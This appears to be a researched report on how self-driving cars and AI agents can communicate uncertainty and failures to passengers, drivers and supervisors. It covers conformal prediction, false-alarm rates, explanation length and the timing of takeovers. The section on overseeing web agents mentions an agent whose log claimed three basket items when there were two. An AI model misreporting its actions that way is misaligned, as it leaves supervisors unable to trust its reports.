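*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports this weakness in language models. The explainers it studies break a model's internal activity down into features learned from ordinary text. When the text changed, for example to another language, the model used patterns of activity that the explainer hadn't learned to represent, and the explanations became less faithful. Realigning the explainer with a sample of the new text reduced the problem. A similar repair might help a car in a new city, but it requires a sample, which nobody has for an edge case before it happens.

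An explanation can stay fluent even when the camera images it should rely on are missing. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models that handle images and text on driving questions, first with camera images and then with black ones. On multiple-choice questions about what nearby objects were doing, GPT-4o scored 59% with the camera images and 59.5% with the black ones. The questions mentioned which camera had seen the object and where, which was often enough for a good guess. Some models did much worse with black images, but models generally didn't mention a problem with the images unless the question did.

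Newer models are still poor at recognising their own mistakes. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) added glare, fog, blur and lens obstructions to driving images. On one set of questions, glare cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42% to 30% and widened the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 50 to 63 percentage points. The researchers also tested how often a measure of Alpamayo 1.5's uncertainty was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one. Across two sets of questions and all image conditions, it was higher 52% to 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

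### How a system can notice unfamiliar input

The most direct approach is to measure how far a new scene is from the training data. The software turns the scene into an embedding and calculates:

D = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here z is the new embedding, μ is the average embedding of the training scenes, and Σ records how much each number in the embedding varies and which ones vary together. Knowing which numbers vary together is useful because a nearly black road is ordinary at night but strange at noon. However, the distance only reflects differences that the embedding captures. It may be small for fresh tar if training never required the network to distinguish tar from shadow. It may also be large for a purple van, even though the van's colour makes no difference to the driving.

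Engineers can also train several models from different random starting points and check whether they agree. Five models might all give about a 98% chance of an object when a parked car is ahead, but range from 10% to 90% for fresh tar, because their training didn't determine the answer. This takes about five times as much computation, and models that share training data can also share a mistake. The 2026 thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* notes another problem, which is that when robots sample their actions at random, those actions can vary greatly from one moment to the next. A robot that could pass a box safely on either side may produce conflicting plans without being in any difficulty.

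Distance and disagreement both produce a score, but the designer still has to decide what score is worrying. Conformal prediction sets a threshold from data:

1. Engineers set aside n labelled situations that the model didn't train on, called the calibration set.
2. They give each one a score for how badly the model's prediction fitted the truth, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
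3. They choose an acceptable error rate, α, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q̂ is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In a new situation, the system keeps every label whose score is no higher than q̂.

With 999 calibration situations and α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th score. If that score is 0.7, the system keeps every label with a probability of at least 30%. Suppose the model gives fresh tar a 55% chance of being an object, 40% of being clear road and 5% of being an animal. The system then keeps both "object" and "clear road", which shows that it can't tell which is correct.

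The guarantee is that the set of labels, C(x), contains the true one, y, at least as often as the designer asked:

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

This holds if the new situation is exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 situations is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. Real data often violate the exchangeability assumption (*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, 2025).

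Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all situations. If one situation in 1,000 is an edge case, the system could get every edge case wrong and still meet its 95% target. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows the same weakness in medicine, where the guarantee doesn't cover individual classes of image and fails when the mix of classes changes.

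The guarantee weakens gradually as conditions change. *C-GRPO* (2026) gives a bound based on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. Suppose a power cut raises the share of unfamiliar situations from one in 1,000 to one in ten. The distance is then at most 0.099, so the guarantee falls from 95% to about 85%. If the new conditions have nothing in common with the old ones, the distance is 1 and no guarantee remains. Actual coverage in the paper's language-model tests stayed above the bound, but a designer can't rely on that.

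Acting on a warning can also change the conditions the system was calibrated for. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating the safety margins changes how the agents behave, which may invalidate the guarantee calculated before the update. For example, if a car starts leaving larger gaps, other drivers will cut in more often than they did in its calibration data.

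Correcting for changed conditions can make a system's predictions less useful. The correction that Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) tested on image classifiers in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* recovered some of the lost coverage but left more labels in each set. If a car keeps "object", "clear road" and "animal" as possible labels for every dark patch, the set will usually include the right one but will rarely help anyone decide what to do.

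### Why most warnings are false

Engineers can also use a conformal threshold as an alarm. They calibrate it on ordinary situations so that, for example, no more than 2% of them trigger a warning. This limits false alarms but doesn't determine how many edge cases the alarm catches.

Suppose it catches 95% of them, and that one situation in 1,000 is an edge case. In 100,000 situations:

| | Edge cases | Ordinary situations | Total |
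|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| No warning | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 warnings are correct, or about 4.5%. Catching every edge case would raise this only to 4.8%, because the false alarms come from the far larger number of ordinary situations. For half the warnings to be correct, there could be only 95 false alarms:

95 ÷ 99,900 ≈ 0.095%

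The false-alarm rate would therefore have to fall from one in 50 ordinary situations to about one in 1,050. A stricter threshold could achieve that, but it would probably also miss more edge cases.

Tests in which failures are common hide this problem. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) improved a conformal failure detector for robot arms by adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. On one real robot, the detector's F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But an alarm that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, which implies that more than half of the robot's attempts failed. A detector that does well under those conditions could still produce mostly false alarms in ordinary traffic.

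If the car assessed a new situation every ten seconds and showed its driver every warning, the driver would get seven or eight warnings an hour, but a correct one only about every three hours. If the warnings were independent, about two in five drivers would get 20 false alarms before their first correct warning. People who get many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which human factors researchers call the cry-wolf effect. For drivers who keep checking, each check takes attention away from the road. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) cites research by Koo and colleagues which found that continuous explanations can overload drivers and distract them from their main task.

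The warnings are still useful to the car. A situation that triggers one is about 45 times as likely as an average one to be an edge case, which may justify slowing slightly or saving the sensor data. The car could also run a second check before interrupting anyone. If that check confirmed 95% of the real edge cases and 5% of the false alarms, about 47% of the remaining warnings would be correct, and the car would still catch 90 of the 100 edge cases. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, so the second should use a different sensor or method.

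### What a wrong explanation costs

A system that explains itself confidently when it should admit doubt can lose trust even if it drives well. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw nine scenes, and the analysis covered 24. Every scene had three versions with identical, correct driving but different explanations. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the explanation was accurate, gave the wrong reason (a cyclist), or gave the wrong action and the wrong reason (merging right because of a cyclist).

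| Average result | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |

People rated identical driving lower when the explanation was wrong, which surprised the researchers. The lower ratings were reasonable, because a car that reports a cyclist instead of a pedestrian may have misidentified the person. The loss of confidence in the driving is justified if the perception software made the mistake, but not if a separate language model made it while phrasing the explanation.

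People were less comfortable, less willing to rely on the car and less confident in its driving when they thought the situation could cause more harm. They were more willing to rely on it when the driving was harder, perhaps because they doubted that they could do better themselves. An explanation that gave the wrong reason reduced comfort more in difficult scenes but less in potentially harmful ones, possibly because comfort was already low in the harmful scenes. When the explanation named the wrong action, confidence fell further if that action would have caused a crash.

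People would probably notice a wrong explanation less often than these results suggest. Everyone saw each scene three times and could compare the explanation with a clear view of the road. A passenger whose car stops for no visible reason has little to compare an explanation with. A passenger who doesn't notice the mistake might not lose any trust, but would learn something false about when the car fails.

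The passenger's own question can produce such a mistake. Atakishiyev and colleagues showed five driving scenes to a model called LLaVA and asked about things the car wasn't doing, such as why it was turning right when it was going straight. The model gave flawed answers in all five scenes, although its answers to accurate questions seemed reasonable. The researchers attribute this to a known tendency of such models to follow the wording of a question more than the image. They meant the questions as a stress test, but a confused passenger could easily ask a similar one by accident. Someone who asks which pedestrian the car stopped for may get a description of a pedestrian when the real cause was tar.

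In the same study, nearly all of the 20 people who judged the answers recognised the flawed ones, though the researchers had made this easier by telling them what the car was really doing. Afterwards, 17 said that incorrect answers would affect how safe they felt, and 14 said that regular mistakes would make them uncomfortable. These were predictions made in a questionnaire, so they are weaker evidence than the ratings in the larger study.

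### Number, category or missing input

If low sun blinds the front camera of a stopped car, the screen could show a number ("62% sure the lane is clear"), a category ("low confidence") or the missing input ("the sun is blinding the front camera"). Most recent evidence about these choices comes from people using chatbots and decision aids, who have more time than a driver and can usually look for an answer elsewhere.

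In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), most of the eight participants preferred confidence percentages to labels such as "high" and "low", but they interpreted the percentages differently. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it to be the proportion of the answer that was correct or that came from the source. The researchers then tested percentages, labels and sources with 5,151 people. Confidence and source indicators had small effects on how people saw the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether its answer was right.

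A certainty score can still affect what people do. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which 208 people decided whether to accept an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. Participants accepted 63% of the verdicts when the system's certainty was high and 47% when it was low. One group saw only the certainty percentage, while another also saw which pieces of evidence had raised or lowered it. The second group accepted slightly fewer wrong verdicts (32% against 36%) and slightly fewer correct ones, but neither difference was statistically significant.

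*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI teammates and found that stated confidence poorly predicted whether they switched answers. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. By contrast, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which vague hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate.

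More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with an AI system more often but didn't make them better at detecting its errors. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an expert user called a display of uncertain forecasts "Far too much information", and others reacted similarly. A note on how to read the display didn't solve the problem.

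The evidence closest to driving comes from a virtual-reality experiment in which 26 pedestrians met a self-driving car at a crossing. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) compared a car that displayed how confident it was that it would give way with one that conveyed uncertainty through its movement. The pedestrians preferred the explicit display and found it more effective. They also viewed the car more positively when it displayed higher confidence, which would be dangerous if that confidence were unreliable.

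None of these experiments compared all three kinds of message during an unexpected failure, but naming a missing input seems the best choice when the system can identify one, because it tells people what to check. A remote assistant who knows that the sun has blinded the front camera can look at another camera, while one who sees "62%" first has to find out what the problem is. The *Show me the evidence* result is a reason for caution, but a single missing input is much easier to understand than the explanations in that study, which were several sentences long and which some participants found contradictory.

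Often the system can't identify the cause of a failure. A high distance score shows that the scene is unusual, but not which part of it, such as tar, caused the problem. The screen should show that the cause is unknown, along with any facts that the logs can confirm, such as "Stopped: camera software reported an object. Cause not confirmed." A percentage for how likely a cause is would be worth adding only if engineers had checked it against enough similar failures, and they probably have too few for a true edge case.

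## Decide how much to say

The message "Stopped: camera software reported an object. Cause not confirmed" is nine words long, and the car's logs could probably supply several hundred more. Extra detail can help people predict what the car will do next, but it takes time to read and can distract them from the problem. Experiments on drivers, and on people who check other kinds of software, give some idea of which details help but don't establish an ideal length.

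### What a few extra words did to drivers

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 students in a driving simulator with a car that braked by itself for hazards. About a second before it braked, one group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead") and a fourth heard nothing.

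Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 for those who also heard the reason. Hearing only the reason made no difference to the driving. Drivers who heard both messages drove most safely but felt worst about it. The researchers think even seven words were too much to process at that moment, though they didn't measure workload. They also suggest that hearing only "Car is braking" led drivers to leave too much to the car.

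The groups had only about 16 people each, and only one of the six driving measures, road-edge excursions, differed significantly. The car braked for real hazards, so the experiment shows little about how drivers respond to an explanation of a mistake.

Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested a much richer display. Their 40 drivers used a simulated car that steered itself but sometimes handed the steering back. Half had only a basic display. The others also saw a cloud that grew and turned from yellow to red as the car approached its limits, with a short text explaining the cause and what to do. They heard sounds and felt the steering wheel vibrate as well.

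Over three weekly sessions, trust rose by a median of one point out of ten with the richer display and did not rise with the basic one. Workload was also higher with the richer display, at 21.6 out of 60 compared with 16.2. The researchers consider both workload scores very low, and practice reduced workload by nearly as much as the richer display added.

The richer display improved steering only in fog, where drivers who had it stayed about 0.29 metres from the lane centre after the handover, compared with 0.43 metres for the other group. The text in fog appeared for only three seconds, and these drivers didn't look at the instrument panel any more than the others. They may have noticed the coloured cloud out of the corner of their eye. Before sharp bends the text stayed up for 20 seconds, and drivers learned more about the car's limits but steered no better. The researchers suggest that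 text and icons help people understand a system and that simple signals help them act. However, they proposed this after seeing the results, and the sounds and vibrations may also have contributed.

Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *Information vs situation*, studied a case that neither experiment covered, in which a car behaves strangely for no visible reason. They showed 206 drivers pictures online of a car that slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street before a school came into view from behind some trees. Half the drivers saw a screen like an ordinary satnav, and the rest saw a list of everything the car was processing, along with its recommended action.

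During the unexplained slowdown, people with the detailed screen reported more trust and comfort. The effect was fairly small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the detailed screen would be more comfortable about 64% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% if the screen had no effect. Once the school was visible, the difference was no longer significant.

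These drivers could read for as long as they liked and had no car to control, and the researchers didn't measure workload. The detailed screen also contained so many items that nobody can tell which helped, and a single line about a school ahead might have helped just as much.

Risk may change how people react to detail, but the evidence conflicts. Tanevska and colleagues summarise a 2020 experiment by Ha and others in which explanations that gave a cause for the car's behaviour produced the most trust when the risk seemed low and the least when it seemed high. But in the highway scenario that Tanevska's team tested, where another car cut in dangerously, people with the detailed screen trusted their car more.

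### How detail can hide an error

More detail can make people worse at catching mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four preregistered experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices using a simple pricing model. Within each experiment, everyone saw practically the same predictions, but some people also saw the formula behind them, which used either two or eight features of the apartment.

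People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw no formula, even though following them would have made their own estimates more accurate.

Showing people the formula did the most harm with an apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The New York version of the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. In the other, people had written down their own estimates before they saw the model.

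The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. So in the last experiment, they showed some participants a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. For these participants, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

A remote assistant might benefit from a similar message, such as "Unusual road surface ahead of the car." But the message in the experiment appeared only when an apartment really was unusual. Most of a car's warnings about rare situations would be false alarms, so assistants would have less reason to heed them.

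### Whether to cut accuracy or coverage

When a full explanation is too long, a designer can either simplify it or leave parts out. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues compared these options in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013). They distinguished soundness (how truthful each part of an explanation is) from completeness (how much of the system it covers). Their 17 participants listened to songs that a program had recommended and read paper sheets explaining why it chose them. The least sound sheets attributed a choice to one feature, such as loudness, when it came from 100 decision trees using several features.

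Three of the four people who understood the program best had received the most complete and most truthful explanations, although the researchers had expected a medium level of both qualities to work best. Completeness seemed to matter more than truthfulness. Some of the worst mental models came from people whose explanations were truthful but incomplete. People with complete but oversimplified explanations understood more, but they gave the three lowest trust ratings. One of them couldn't see why the program "keeps going back to" loudness.

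Kulesza and colleagues conclude that if people won't read a full explanation, designers should give up some soundness rather than completeness. That may suit a music service, but it is bad advice for an urgent message about a car, because the passenger may act on a false statement immediately. Leaving facts out, keeping every remaining statement true, and giving a fuller account later is safer. The study also had only four or five people in each group, and they had up to two hours to build their mental models.

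Every participant at some point assumed the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. People fill the gaps in an explanation with guesses like this, and after a failure the guess may be dangerous. The safety driver of Motional's test car assumed the car had recognised a cyclist, but its planner received no data about cyclists. A short message that the planner couldn't use data about cyclists would have helped more than a long account of the data it did use.

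### Checking an AI agent's work

People who supervise AI agents on the web have a similar problem. An agent that looks up prices or fills a shopping basket leaves a long log, and the supervisor has to use it to work out whether the agent made a mistake.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of an agent called Magentic-UI, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants had the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. They found this long and repetitive, and still missed errors. On a question about how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a basket and believed it, although the basket contained only two.

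The second study compared three shorter displays. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a list of the task's requirements and how the agent had met them. Those who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the process looked reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display that showed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it than with the original log, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were also more confident with the new display that the agent was right. The studies were small, but this result suggests that speed alone is a poor measure of how well a summary works.

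Much of a log is irrelevant. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 recorded web tasks and found that agents took about 12 steps per task, only three of which were useful for checking the answer. Their software picks out the web pages that matter and lets the user click around in them. The 14 people who tried it checked answers faster and with less effort, at least on the tasks they got right. However, in a separate test the software missed about 14% of the relevant pages, and users can't easily notice a missing page.

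The most useful fact may also be one that the agent ignored. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed runs contained earlier evidence against the error, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. About 63% of all failures therefore contained evidence that no agent acted on. A summary of what the agent did and concluded would probably leave that evidence out.

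For the car that stops on fresh tar, the ignored evidence might be a radar reading that showed an empty lane. The message "Camera reports object, radar reports none" is only six words, and it gives a remote assistant a good reason to look closely at the video.

### How to choose the facts

An explanation can be much shorter if it answers only the question the person is really asking. Someone who asks why the car stopped usually wants to know why it stopped instead of doing something else. Winikoff's method gives this kind of contrastive explanation, and it cut an agent's reasons for picking up its staff card from six items to two. When Winikoff ran it on 1,000 randomly generated agents, full explanations grew longer as decisions became more complex. Once full explanations passed about ten items, though, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length.

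Winikoff then tested full and contrastive explanations on 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone and got full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Median trust, out of five, was 3.5 to 3.7 with contrastive explanations, 3.3 to 3.5 with none, and 3.0 to 3.2 with full ones. Contrastive explanations did significantly better than full ones, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less sure that the system had done the right thing than people who got no explanation.

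Because Winikoff regarded both systems as trustworthy, this result suggests that a long explanation can create doubts that the system's behaviour doesn't justify. It doesn't mean designers should keep quiet after a failure, when some loss of trust is reasonable and people may need to know what to do.

With a contrastive explanation, it is hard to know which alternative the person has in mind. A passenger may wonder why the car didn't drive on, steer round the tar or pull over to the kerb. The answers could be, respectively, a reported object, a cyclist alongside and a row of parked cars. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, the explanation covered why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full version.

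The passenger could choose the alternative from a short list. If nobody has chosen one, Winikoff's method keeps every fact relevant to at least one plausible alternative. This makes the explanation longer but avoids leaving out the fact that matters. When the car stops unexpectedly, the designer can usually assume that the passenger expected it to drive on.

Even then, a stop has many causes. The car stopped because its brakes work, because its rules require it to avoid objects, because the camera software reported one, and because a road crew had laid tar that morning. Naming the tar helps the passenger predict when the car will stop again, because the tar is abnormal, while the brakes and the rules are the same on every trip. The message about bedrooms and bathrooms in the apartment experiment worked in much the same way, by pointing out what made that case different.

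What counts as abnormal depends on what the person is used to. A passenger has never seen a car stop for tar, but an engineer who has seen it twenty times may be more interested in last night's software update, which was supposed to prevent it.

The explanation can also leave out what the person can already see. A passenger in a stationary car knows that it has stopped, but a remote assistant who has just opened the request may not. The drivers in Koo and colleagues' study heard "Car is braking" before the braking began, so the message told them something new. A visible fact still belongs in the message if its importance isn't obvious. For example, the passenger can see the tar but has no reason to connect it with the stop.

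### The same failure in 5, 20 and 80 words

Suppose engineers have already traced several false stops to fresh tar. The car stops again, and a remote assistant checks the video and finds nothing else in the lane. The passenger could get any of these messages:

- 5 words: "Camera software misread fresh tar."
- 20 words: "Camera software mistook fresh tar for an object. The lane is clear. Stay seated: the car will move off soon."
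- 80 words: "The camera software mistook a patch of fresh tar for an object in the lane. A remote assistant has checked the video and found the lane clear. The car will move off within a minute, so please stay seated. It may stop again at other fresh tar, because dark, newly laid surfaces look unlike most roads the software learned from. Wet roads and shadows have not caused this fault in tests. Engineers plan to release a repair early next month."

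The reading times below assume four words a second, which is a fairly typical speed for an adult reading silently.

| Length | Reading time | What the passenger can predict | What the passenger can't predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 1.25 seconds | The car may stop again on fresh tar | Whether and when it will move |
| 20 words | 5 seconds | It will also move off soon without the passenger's help | Whether wet roads or shadows could stop it too |
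| 80 words | 20 seconds | It will probably cope with wet roads and shadows, but fresh tar will remain a problem until next month | Whether it will stop at any particular patch of tar, or fail for some unrelated reason |

The passenger must first decide whether to stay in the car, and the shortest message doesn't help with that. If there were room for only five words, "Stay seated. Car moving soon" would be more useful, although it explains nothing. The 20-word message covers both the decision and the cause. The longest message adds 60 words, mostly about the rest of the trip and later ones, and they delay the instruction to stay seated until about ten seconds in.

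A driver supervising the car at 30 mph would travel 17 metres while reading the first message, 67 metres during the second and 268 metres during the third. These are minimum figures, because the driver also has to notice the message, work out what it means and look back at the road. Monsaingeon and colleagues showed some of their text for three seconds, long enough to read about 12 words at the same reading speed, and suspected that drivers hadn't had time to read it.

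For remote staff, a few extra seconds of reading per message also lengthen the queue when many cars ask for help at once.

### Short message first, detail on request

The screen can show the passenger the 20-word message with a button labelled "Will this happen again?" that opens the rest of the 80-word version. Designers call this layered or progressive disclosure. Some of the people who helped Tanevska and colleagues design their screens wanted to adjust the amount of information. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until somebody asks for them, though they didn't test the idea.

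*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) tested layering with 32 people who reviewed a property recommendation tool. They read either a summary or a detailed account of the data behind it, either all at once or in steps. Detail in steps led to the best critiques of the tool, with a workload similar to that of the summaries. Detail all at once didn't consistently beat the summaries. People felt more comfortable with the summaries even though these led to weaker critiques, so a designer who only asks passengers which version they like may choose one that tells them too little.

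This evidence is encouraging but weak, because each group had about eight people. The participants also knew they would have to write a critique, which gave them a reason to read on.

A passenger has no such reason and may never press the button. Kulesza and colleagues cite research by Bunt and others in which people who had no direct control over a system showed very little interest in having it explained. Most robotaxi passengers have no direct control over the car. Those with the worst misunderstandings may be the least likely to ask, because a passenger who wrongly believes that the car has stopped for a hidden hazard thinks they already know the reason.

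The first message has to include any fact that could change what the person does. Suppose a car has stopped with traffic passing close to its doors, and an eight-word warning takes two seconds to read. Showing it to 100 passengers takes 200 seconds of their time in total. If the warning is behind a button that only 20 of them press, the other 80 may open a door without having seen it.

The first message must also be true on its own. If a system displayed "Object in lane" and noted only in a second layer that the object was probably tar, it would mislead everyone who read only the first message.

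The software can also open the second layer by itself when the passenger is likely to need it. After one false stop, the 20-word message is probably enough. If the car stops for tar again ten minutes later, the passenger has good reason to wonder how often this will happen, and the screen could show the longer explanation.

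## Choose the moment, the channel and the fit to the person

A short, accurate message can still fail if it arrives while the passenger is reading or the driver is reaching for the wheel. Timing comes first because it limits which channels can work and how many words people can take in.

### Before or after the car acts

In *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019), 32 people took four short drives in a simulated car that drove itself throughout. Each drive contained three surprises. On one drive, the car explained its actions seven seconds before it took them, with messages such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On another, it did so within a second after acting. On a third, it announced the problem and then asked permission to act, and on the fourth, it gave no explanation.

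People trusted the car most when it explained itself before it acted. Explaining afterwards didn't raise trust significantly compared with giving no explanation. Asking permission didn't help much either, and people rated the car that asked as less trustworthy and less intelligent than the one that explained itself and went ahead. Workload and anxiety didn't differ significantly between the drives.

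The four drives contained different events, which may account for part of the difference. The simulated car also always did something reasonable, which is a bigger problem for anyone designing for failures. A real car can announce a mistaken stop in advance only if it makes the mistake early enough. At 30 mph, a car travels 94 metres in seven seconds. If its camera software misreads a patch of tar from 30 metres away, the car has about two seconds before reaching it.

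### When people want an explanation at all

Explaining every action in advance would soon become tiresome, so researchers have tried to find out which moments need an explanation. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed 18 people 38 driving clips and asked them to imagine being passengers. The average need for an explanation ranged from 2.27 to 8.22 out of 10 across the clips. People disagreed most about a car that was gradually speeding up and least about one that braked suddenly. From these two clips alone, the researchers infer that people agree about emergencies and disagree about ordinary driving. Whether a clip showed a near-crash accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ratings.

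They also trained software to predict from video when people would want an explanation. Given one moment that needed an explanation and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly 68% of the time at best, compared with 54% for a random baseline. The software is not accurate enough to be used by itself to decide when a car should give an explanation.

In *TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), passengers asked for an explanation only about once every seven minutes on average. The 29 participants rode for about half an hour on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself, with the human driver hidden behind a partition, and said "now" whenever they wanted an explanation. Two never asked, and one asked 19 times. More than half of the actions they asked about were stops or slowdowns.

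In about half the requests, passengers asked only what the car was doing, and in the rest they also asked why. Those who asked about stopping or slowing often wanted the reason as well. These findings hardly support the conclusion that Kim and Kim (2025) draw from this line of research in *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles*, that passengers need to know what the car is doing rather than why.

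Surprise seems to be a good guide to who wants an explanation. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) described a kitchen robot's odd behaviour to 33 people. In one scene, the robot went to open the dishwasher when participants expected it to collect the cups first. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. If half of people wanted an explanation at one level of surprise, about 77% would want one at the next level.

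The researchers turned this into a rule. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that people expect to follow it. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it beforehand and then adds it to the list. The rule prevents tedious repetition, but the list records only what the robot usually does, not whether it was right, so a car that had explained one false stop would treat the next one as expected and not explain it.

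Risk is another possible trigger for explanations. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) drove passengers in real vehicles and overlaid explanations on their view, either constantly or only in risky traffic. They found that timing explanations by estimated risk could be useful, particularly when passengers were overwhelmed with information. This is a good reason to cut back a crowded display in quiet traffic, but weaker support for using risk as the only trigger.

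Both triggers would have missed the cyclist failure in Motional's track tests, because the driver expected the car to stop and the planner had no data to estimate the risk. The car therefore also needs triggers that depend on neither the driver's expectations nor the planner's risk estimate, such as braking by the backup system.

### A time budget for a takeover

In a takeover, a car that has been driving itself hands control to the person on board. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe two steps. The driver first responds to the car's request by taking the wheel and pedals, then does whatever the traffic requires. This usually takes a few seconds in total.

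Even a one-word message takes up some of that time. In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2025) had 17 people play a computer game in which they moved a figure between three lanes to collect coins of the colour named on the screen. The players took 2.58 seconds on average to act on each one-word cue, close to the three seconds that the researchers' earlier model had predicted. They were already looking at the screen, and nothing was at stake. A driver who has to look up from a phone would probably take longer.

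A designer can use this figure in a rough budget:

Time for extra words = time available − time to look up − time to read and act on one word − time to check the traffic

Suppose a typical driver needs one second to look up, three to read and act on one word, and two to check the traffic, or six seconds in all. A slower driver needs two, four and three, or nine in all. At four words a second, this leaves:

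| Time before the driver must have acted | Typical driver can read | Slower driver can read |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6 seconds | 1 word | Nothing |
| 8 seconds | 9 words | Nothing |
| 10 seconds | 17 words | 5 words |

Only the three seconds for a typical driver's response comes from an experiment, and a designer should measure the other figures in a simulator. The slower driver matters more than the typical one, because a message that half of drivers can't finish in time is dangerous. With ten seconds, the slower driver could read "Brake. Object in your lane," but with eight, they would have no time to read anything.

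Before writing a message, designers should therefore work out how many seconds the driver will have to read it. If there is no time to read, the car should use a signal that the driver has practised and doesn't have to read. If there is time for a few words, they should cover what to do and where to look. The car should explain the failure only once the driver has it under control.

A 2018 experiment by Körber and others gives some support for waiting before explaining. The car asked drivers to take over, then told them why 14 seconds later. According to Du and colleagues' summary, the explanation didn't significantly raise trust, but drivers felt they understood the system and the takeovers better. That is a reasonable outcome if the aim is calibrated trust, although feeling that you understand a system is weaker evidence of understanding than being able to predict what it will do.

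The car could also allow more time by asking for help sooner, but it would have less evidence that it needed help, so more of its requests would be false alarms.

### What each channel interrupts

Drivers can listen to a warning while they check the traffic, although speech is slower than reading, at roughly two and a half words a second. The five-word warning would take about two seconds to hear. Drivers still have to understand what they hear, so speech doesn't make a long explanation safe.

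Passengers' eyes are often busy too. In Kim and colleagues' *TimelyTale* rides, people spent 42% of the time on their phones and another 11% reading books, so they could easily have missed text on the car's own screen. The researchers cite other work suggesting that spoken explanations suit people whose eyes are busy.

There is less evidence that speech improves trust. In a master's thesis, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, Avgousti (2025) tested spoken and written explanations on 36 people in virtual reality. Trust was higher with speech, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Avgousti also warns that too many spoken messages may prompt people to act hastily.

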